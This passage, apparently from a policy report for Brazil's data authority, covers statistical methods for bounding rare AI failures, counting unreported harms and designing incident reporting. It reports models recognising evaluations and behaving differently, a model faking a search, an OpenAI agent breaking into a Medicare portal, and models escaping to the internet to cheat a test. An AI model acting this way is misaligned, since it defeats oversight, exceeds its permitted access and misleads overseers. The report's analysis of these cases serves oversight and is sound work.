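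Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and testers try *n* conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

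p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. The table applies it to a service with a billion conversations a week.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
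| 30,000,000 | 1 per ten million | 100 |

A model that passes 100,000 tests may never fail, or it may fail 30,000 times a week. The test results can't show which, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate.

If testers do find failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 17/*n* after ten. Suppose one developer runs a million tests and finds ten failures, while another runs 1,000 and finds none. The first can show that its failure rate is below 17 per million, but the second can only show that its rate is below 3,000 per million. A law based only on observed failures would favour the second developer and reward it for testing less, so a regulator should compare the bounds.

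The real bound can be much higher than 3/*n*. If the person or program grading the answers detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Repeating questions can raise the bound more. If 100,000 test conversations consist of 1,000 questions asked 100 times each, and the fault depends on the question, the bound is closer to 3/1,000 than to 3/100,000.

Testers also need to vary the wording of their requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to trick the system under test. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

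### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, like OpenAI's on self-harm, do not meet this condition.

Tests can also leave out a whole kind of conversation. If that kind makes up a share *w* of real use, the bound on the overall failure rate is roughly *w* + 3/*n*. Suppose the testers overlooked a regional dialect of Portuguese that accounts for 0.1% of a billion weekly conversations. Up to a million conversations could then fail every week, however many tests the developer ran in standard Portuguese. Tests can also miss conversations that take place in unusual conditions, such as a flood.

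Replaying real conversations can make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. After the model's release, they repeated the count on its real conversations to check their forecasts.

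When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But its forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

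The team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies and found none. By the rule of three, this would rule out any that occur more than 0.43 times per 100,000 replies. The researchers claimed to have ruled out only those above 2.9 per 100,000, because they assumed that an auditor might miss a new behaviour until it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Regulators should expect similar caution from any developer that claims to have found no unknown faults, since nobody can tell a grader exactly what to look for.

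An authority without access to a company's records can still use the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The ANPD could therefore make its own rough check if it could run the model and had enough conversations from Brazilian users.

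### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no harmful answers provides more information if testers also measure how close the model came to giving one. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When they took only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

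Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that the test itself is too small to contain. They rely on extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the queries that people are likely to send, for example 1,000.
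2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line.
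5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in step 4 means that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore have a 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ chance, or about 2%, which is twenty times the highest risk in the test.

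The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for each of 19 sets of dangerous instructions. They used a small group of queries to forecast the highest risk in a larger group, then measured the actual risk. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

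With a tenfold margin, a forecast of 100 harmful answers could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000. The experiments also tested an easier problem than the one regulators face. The largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and both sets of queries came from the same source. A forecast for billions of conversations would have to extend the line much further, and because the line depends on only ten queries, an unusual sample can change its slope.

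Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast fails when the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input. The forecast line then describes only the common inputs, and the worst real cases lie far above it. On toxic prompts from WildChat, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

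One proposed solution is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Without a safeguard, however, training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one such run, the highest probability that a model would leak a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5 while the forecast became more accurate. Developers who report an accurate forecast should therefore also report the level of risk forecast.

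The second step takes a lot of computation because it involves generating thousands of answers to every query. Angell and colleagues (2026) reduce this by creating a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collecting harmful answers from it and weighting each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but it requires access to the model's weights, so a regulator would need the developer's help to use it on a closed model.

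Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model by concentrating on partly written answers that seem likely to go wrong. A LessWrong forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reports a larger saving on a small model. One reader objected that the technique could follow a single insult as it becomes more likely and miss all the others, and so underestimate the total.

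Underestimating a rare harm is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily. All these methods require someone to specify the harm in advance, so they don't replace a search for new kinds of failure.

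### High scores and consistent answers

Most published test scores are averages over single attempts, which can hide unreliable performance. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. These models could solve a problem in every family given several chances, so they mostly had the ability but did not use it reliably.

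Google's researchers built each family around a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the remaining 14% doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a benefits chatbot that reads only text might do much better.

The results show that a single-try score can mislead anyone who relies on a model repeatedly. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten right answers in a row is only 74%. A regulator should ask for a consistency score when a service makes many decisions about the same person, or when one wrong step ruins a long procedure.

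Small differences between high scores also matter more than they seem to. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% makes a tenth as many errors, but a test with 544 questions is too small to confirm such an improvement. By the rule of three, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.55%. If the four variants in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the test effectively has only 136 independent questions, and the bound rises to 2.2%.

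### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, which makes its results a poor guide to real use. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model was best at telling them apart.

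Models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests, largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which is another advantage of testing with replayed conversations.

A model may detect that it is being tested even if its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish test prompts from real ones.

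It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In some, changing a model's awareness of the test also changed how safely it behaved, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding statements of awareness to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on its answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

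Tests can underestimate or overestimate harm. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no real consequences. More tests of the same kind would not help, since even 30 million recognisable tests may show only how the model behaves in tests. A regulator could ask developers to report how often the model identifies their tests as tests, and how often it mistakes real conversations for tests. If the two rates are far apart, a clean test result is weak evidence about real use.

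### What evidence should suffice before anyone is harmed

Because item XXX covers "potential" effects, a regulator has to know what evidence is enough when no harm has occurred yet. One answer, based on the bill's principle of precaution, is that the developer should have to show that its system is safe. Even after 100,000 tests without a failure, a system could still fail thousands of times a week, and an authority that waits for proof of harm is in effect using the public as test subjects. Some of those harms, such as a death from a wrong dose, are irreversible.

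Companies can object that anyone can claim that anything might cause a harm nobody has observed. The rule of three supports this objection because its upper bound never reaches zero, and the bound is the same for a spelling corrector and a medical chatbot that have each passed 100,000 tests. If systemic risk only required a harm that nobody had ruled out, every system would carry it and the label would be useless.

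The law could deal with both concerns by dividing the burden of proof. A regulator who alleges a potential harm would first have to describe how the system could cause it and give some evidence that this is realistic. This evidence could be a failure or near miss in testing, a forecast from measured probabilities, or the record of a similar system. For deaths and other irreversible harms, a credible expert account of how the harm would happen should be enough, because the first observed case may be fatal. The case against the spelling corrector would never get past this first stage for drug doses, but it might for privacy if a tester had once seen it reveal another user's text.

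The developer would then have to show that the harm is rare enough for the expected amount of use. If people will use a system *N* times a year and the law tolerates at most *H* harms in that period, the developer needs about

n = 3N/H

clean and realistic tests. The benefits chatbot in the earlier example gives six million answers a year. If the authority tolerated 600 seriously wrong answers, 30,000 clean tests would be enough, but if it tolerated only six, the developer would need three million. The authority should set *H* for each kind of harm before it sees any results, because otherwise a developer could argue for whatever number its system happens to meet. Where direct testing is too expensive, an extreme-value forecast could take its place, with a safety margin of at least ten to allow for its usual error.

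If *H* is less than three, the formula makes *n* larger than *N*, so the developer would need more tests than the system will have uses. Clean tests alone therefore cannot show that a harm will almost never happen. For the most serious harms, the developer would have to remove the dangerous function, add a check that fails independently of the model, or release the system in stages and rely partly on reports from users.

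Evidence that is sufficient at release can become insufficient as use of a system grows. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound allows for 0.15 expected failures in 5,000 conversations but 1,500 in 50 million. A developer should have to repeat the calculation whenever use exceeds the assumed *N*, instead of relying on the single assessment in Article 29, and should have to run more tests if the old ones are no longer enough.

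## Correcting for harms that nobody reports

A developer that can't run enough tests before release depends on users to report problems afterwards, but most harms are never reported to anyone who counts them. In the benefits chatbot example, the chatbot misstates the rule for one kind of worker and gives 20,000 people wrong advice in a year. The table uses made-up shares to show how many of those cases remain at each step from the harm to the authority's register.

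| Step | Share who get this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
| They receive wrong advice | | 20,000 |
| They notice that they lost something | 20% | 4,000 |
| They connect the loss to the chatbot | 50% | 2,000 |
| They find somewhere to report it, and do | 10% | 200 |
| The company passes the report to the authority | 10% | 20 |

The authority receives one report for every thousand people who got the wrong advice.

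If someone believes the advice, she never applies for the benefit, so she gets no refusal letter and has no reason to suspect a loss. Others learn of the loss from a union or a lawyer but blame the agency. A job applicant may not know that a model read her CV, and a doctor treating someone like the man who took sodium bromide would have to ask where the idea came from.

Even people who connect a harm to AI may not know where to report it. In the EU, anyone has been able to complain to the AI Office since August, and whistleblowers and companies that build on a model have their own channels, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But these channels only help people who know about them. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, found that about a third of health professionals there did not know how to report a drug reaction.

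Without a formal channel for reporting harms, people complain on social media. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this worked for ChatGPT's sycophantic update because the fault affected everyone and the posts about it were funny or alarming. Complaints about a dull fault that affects a small group will not spread in the same way.

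Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. A "report" button in the chatbot could easily raise the third share, but it would not bring in reports from the 16,000 people who never noticed. Someone has to check the chatbot's answers to find them.

### What drug safety has measured

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have measured how many go unreported. Most of the figures below come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, and the 5–10% estimate, made in 2006, comes from *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

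| Reactions | Share reported | Actual cases per report |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction: 674 cases in Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Reactions in general, systematic review by Hazell and a colleague | As low as 6% | 17 |
| Reactions in general, 2006 estimate | 5–10% | 10–20 |
| Anaphylaxis, 80 patients | 47.5% | 2.1 |
| Severe skin reactions, 81 patients at one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |

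Even severe reactions to medicines can go unreported, and one of the gravest has the lowest share of cases reported. The number of cases per report ranges from 1.4 to 25, so a regulator can't apply a single multiplier from medicine to AI. AI harms may be even harder to spot, because a doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes but not which chatbots the patient uses.

AI companies can keep a record of every conversation, which makes it easier to copy the method that Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues used in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022). For two eye medicines, they compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively monitored patients. For a chatbot, experts could check a random sample of 10,000 answers. If they found 50 serious errors, the service's six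 million answers a year would contain about 30,000, and a register with 300 reports would hold 1% of them.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

Reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose use of a system triples in one year, harm per use halves, and a news story makes people twice as likely to report harm. The number of reports triples, even though each use does half as much harm. Drug regulators know this problem. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that media attention, a change in the law or the novelty of a drug can all change the number of reports, and that nobody can separate their effects.

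Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating use and harm separately. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure (the amount of use that could lead to the harm) and total harm in each of two periods, and classifies the trend.

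| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A trend is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak to show its direction. The trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable because attackers do not disclose how often they try.

The main example is chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations with Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm. The researchers searched a database of news reports kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and found one case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and general commentary. From user numbers and OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations seeking such support rose from 4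 million to 12 million. Because the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, they classified the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of 59%, and gave "unclassifiable" 32%.

The absolute numbers are probably much too high, because Mengesha and colleagues applied failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary conversations. The trend is more reliable if the tests exaggerated the failure rate by a similar factor in both years.

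The total still rose by 1.6 million conversations, so a regulator needs both the total and the rate. The total matters more for a law about the impact on rights, but the rate helps the regulator decide whether to ask for a better model or for limits on its use.

### Estimating the total from two registers

*Capture-recapture* can estimate how many harms appear in neither of two registers. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

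Suppose the ANPD has 60 reports of wrong benefit advice, a consumer agency has 40, and 8 cases appear in both. The consumer agency therefore has 8/60, or 13%, of the ANPD's cases. If it also has 13% of all cases, the total is 40 ÷ (8/60) = 300. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians prefer Chapman's formula, in which *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two registers and *m* is the overlap:

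N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 41)/9 − 1 ≈ 277

The two registers together contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different cases, so about 185 of the estimated 277 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the registers share only eight cases, and the usual 95% range for the total is about 140 to 420. Even this rough estimate is more informative than the count of 92 recorded cases.

The formula assumes that the registers are independent, meaning that cases in one are as likely as any others to appear in the second. The next table keeps the registers at 60 and 40 reports and changes only the overlap.

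| Cases in both registers | Estimated total | What could produce this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 624 | The first agency tells people that one complaint is enough |
| 8 | 277 | The registers are independent |
| 20 | 118 | Lawyers advise clients to file with both agencies |

If a case in one register is *k* times as likely as the average case to be in the other, the simple estimate equals the true total divided by *k*. A regulator who suspects that *k* is about 2 should double the estimate.

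Registers can also be dependent when neither influences the other, because serious cases are more likely to enter both. If there are 100 serious cases and 900 mild ones, and each register records half of the serious cases and 2% of the mild ones, each register will have 68 cases, with about 25 appearing in both. Chapman's formula then gives 182, less than a fifth of the true total of 1,000. Estimating serious and mild cases separately would remove this bias, but the expected number of mild cases in both registers is less than one, too few for a usable estimate.

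Clerks also have to recognise when two reports describe the same case. If they missed four of the eight matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 277 to 499. Both agencies should therefore record the date, the product and the model version in the same format. The method can't count harms that could never enter either register, such as losses that the victims never noticed, so in practice the result is closer to a minimum.

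### Detecting a group that reports too often

A register can also show whether a fault harms one group more than others, even if nobody knows the total. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of reports with its share of users. The version of their test that works best overall has five steps:

1. List the groups and find μ, each group's share of users.
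2. Choose β, the degree of over-representation that would cause concern, and α, the acceptable chance of any false alarm.
3. Give every group a score of zero.
4. After each report, add ln(1 + λ(*x* − βμ)) to each group's score, where *x* is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 if not. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a report counts, and the algorithm adjusts it as reports arrive.
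5. Flag a group when its score reaches ln(number of groups/α).

Suppose there are 20 groups, α is 0.1 and one group makes up 10% of users. With β at 1.5, the test is whether the group makes more than 15% of reports. If λ is fixed at 1 for simplicity, each report from the group adds ln 1.85 = 0.615 to its score, and each report from anyone else subtracts 0.163. If the group makes 30% of reports, its score rises by about 0.07 per report on average and reaches the threshold, ln 200 = 5.3, after about 75 reports. If it makes only 15%, its score tends to fall.

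This test keeps the chance of any false alarm below α however often an official looks, so the official can run it after every new report instead of waiting for an annual review. An ordinary significance test run that often would eventually flag some group by chance.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived. With β set to 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, although case studies in early 2021 could have prompted the same search.

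Their second dataset, on US mortgage applications in 2019, was harder. It contained 115 groups, and the researchers had to simulate who would complain about a refusal. In the simulation where applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 638 reports at a β of 1.2 to flag its first group, which had a rate of unjustified refusals 1.7 times the average. At a β of 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and raising it, which does not invalidate the test. Another version of the test raised alarms much sooner but sometimes flagged groups with almost no extra risk.

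A group may be over-represented in harm reports because its members suffer more harm or because they report it more readily. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The reverse case is more worrying for a law on rights. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports half as readily has its expected share of reports, so the test will not flag it. Speakers of an Indigenous language could easily be in this position if the complaint form is only in Portuguese. Harm to small groups also takes longer to detect. In the example above, the test would need about 900 reports instead of 75 to flag a group with 1% of users and 3% of reports. For such groups, a regulator should check samples of answers instead of waiting for complaints.

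The test also requires knowing the makeup of the user population. A social security agency knows who its claimants are, but the developer of a general chatbot may know little about who uses it.

### Who has to report, and what counts

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models. The table compares the EU and Californian rules with Article 42 of the Brazilian bill.

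| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Article 42 | Developers, distributors and deployers, to the sector's authority | Danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure, grave violations of fundamental rights | Left to the authority | Only if they endanger life |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | No |
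| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only the deception |

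Article 73 will have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), requires that the incident directly or indirectly "leads to" one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This wording excludes near misses, so a tenfold overdose that a nurse catches would not count. The definition does not require an infringement of rights to be grave, whereas the Brazilian bill does. Mengesha and colleagues still object that it excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

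The Brazilian duty usefully covers deployers of any AI system, such as hospitals and benefit offices, which often see a harm before the developer does. But each sector's authority would receive only its own sector's reports. If a fault in one model caused three incidents each in health, banking and social security, no authority would see all nine. The ANPD should receive a copy of every report, including the model's name and version. Batista's concept of an adverse event does not require damage, so it would also be a good basis for recording near misses.

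### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

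- The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at least 29 days after that. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the next day.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

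Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle delay. The Code's five-day limit for serious security breaches would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the email but still two months after the breach. Such deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't check its logs. A Brazilian drafter could require companies to search the records of autonomous agents at fixed intervals. The government was responsible for the last delay, which a staffed contact point for urgent reports would have reduced.

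The breach might not have counted as a serious incident. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or deleted data, so it is hard to identify a victim. But the breach was a clear warning about what the agent could do.

The Hugging Face breach in July prompted OpenAI to begin the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. In July, two OpenAI models had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in other software and were trying to cheat on a test, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An incident count depends heavily on how hard people look for incidents. OpenAI's total for June rose because someone searched the old records, not because its agents had become more dangerous since.

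高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. However, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the post came first or if Benifei was speaking for Parliament. Herbosch considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

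California's SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower scope a mistake. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

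Few formal incident reports are on record so far. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report when another of its security incidents, known as RubyGems, came to light. According to the article, the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Neither EU nor Californian law requires authorities to publish individual reports, so outsiders learn about them mainly from journalists. Brazil could require the ANPD to publish at least the number of reports by model, sector and type of harm.

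### Whether wide reporting would swamp the regulator

Companies and officials can object that a duty to report every near miss would bury the important cases. Evidence from drug safety partly supports this objection. After EU rules on reporting side effects changed in 2012, reports increased, mainly because patients and other non-professionals sent in more non-serious ones, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, by Stan's count, and could not read thousands of reports a week.

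A flood of unrelated reports can also hide a pattern from a statistical test. Suppose a group with 10% of users makes 60 of 200 reports about wrongful refusals, or 30%. If 1,000 complaints about the chatbot's tone then arrive from all groups in proportion to their size, this group's share of all reports falls to 160 of 1,200, or 13%. A test with β set to 1.5 would no longer flag the group.

The remedy is to sort reports by type of harm before analysing them, as Dai and colleagues did when they selected only reports of myocarditis. Companies could file a full report for each serious incident. For near misses, they could file only a monthly count, along with the number of uses, the model version and a few fixed categories. Officials would ask for details only when a count rose unexpectedly. Existing regulators could also share the work, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI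 Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours because many of these regulators already have the power to act on what reports reveal.

A wide duty to report will still fail if companies expect punishment for honest reports. The Commission tries to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Brazil could go further by reducing penalties for companies that report early and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

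### When few reports mean few harms

A developer with an empty register may be right that its system is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely each harm is to be reported. If each harm independently has a 6% chance of being reported, then by the same reasoning as the rule of three, an empty register is compatible with up to about 48 harms. If the chance is 71.6%, as for severe skin reactions at the Australian centre, it is compatible with at most two.

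A regulator should ask for a measured reporting rate, the share of harms that get reported, before accepting a low count as evidence of safety. Experts can measure it by checking a random sample of conversations for harms and counting how many of those are also in the register. If they find almost no harms in a large sample, the developer deserves the credit. Without this check, the regulator can't rule out that a company with 300 reports is safer than a competitor with three, because the first company may have made reporting easier.

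## Accounting for foreseeable conditions that make harm worse

An accurate harm rate from an ordinary month can be a poor guide to a month with a flood or an election. More people then ask the model for help, they ask about things that changed that morning, and the offices that would normally correct a mistake may be closed. Conditions like these are exacerbating factors, which increase the likelihood or severity of harm from an existing fault in a model.

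| Kind of factor | Examples | Why harm gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Power cut, flood, loss of the mobile network | People can't check an answer elsewhere or reach staff who could correct it |
| Social moments | Election, epidemic | Many people ask about the same new facts at once, and a correction may come too late |
| Users | Children, people in crisis, speakers of languages the model handles poorly | The model makes more mistakes, or the person is less able to notice them |
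| Conditions of use | Very long conversation, no human check, no alternative service | Safeguards weaken, or nobody can stop an error before it affects someone |

Several factors can affect the same person at once, and a test that varies one at a time will miss their combined effect. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, was built partly for Mexican Spanish, because Mexico's crisis services, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress differ from those of English speakers. The largest published benchmark in the field covers only single exchanges in English. A chatbot could do well on that benchmark, pass a separate test of everyday Spanish, and still fail to understand a Mexican user who hints at suicide.

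### Calculating risk across conditions

To include these factors in an estimate, a regulator can divide all uses of a system by condition and add up the contributions:

Overall harm rate = sum over all conditions of (share of uses × harm rate in that condition)

Suppose harm occurs once per million uses in normal conditions and 500 times per million uses during emergencies, which account for 1% of all uses.

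| Condition | Share of uses | Harms per million uses | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Emergency | 1% | 500 | 5.00 |
| All uses | 100% | | 5.99 |

The average is about 6 per million, and 83% of the harm falls in the 1% of uses that occur during emergencies. Halving the harm rate in normal conditions would reduce the average only to 5.5, while halving the emergency rate would reduce it to 3.5. Often nobody has measured the emergency rate, but a regulator can still calculate how high it would have to be to matter. In this example, emergencies would account for half of all harm if their rate were 99 times the normal one.

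The shares in the calculation must be shares of use, not of time. If an emergency lasts for 1% of the year and people use the system three times as much while it lasts, it accounts for about 2.9% of uses, and the average rises to almost 16 per million. The conditions also must not overlap, or some uses will count twice, so children who use the system during a flood need their own row. Because a wrong shelter address can lead to a death, the regulator should also calculate deaths separately from lesser harms.

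Testers can save a great deal of work by simulating the rare condition. If 6,000 tests under emergency conditions produced no harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the harm rate in those conditions at 500 per million. A random sample of the year's conversations would need to be 600,000 in size to include 6,000 from emergencies, and a sample of any size from a month without emergencies would include none.

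### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

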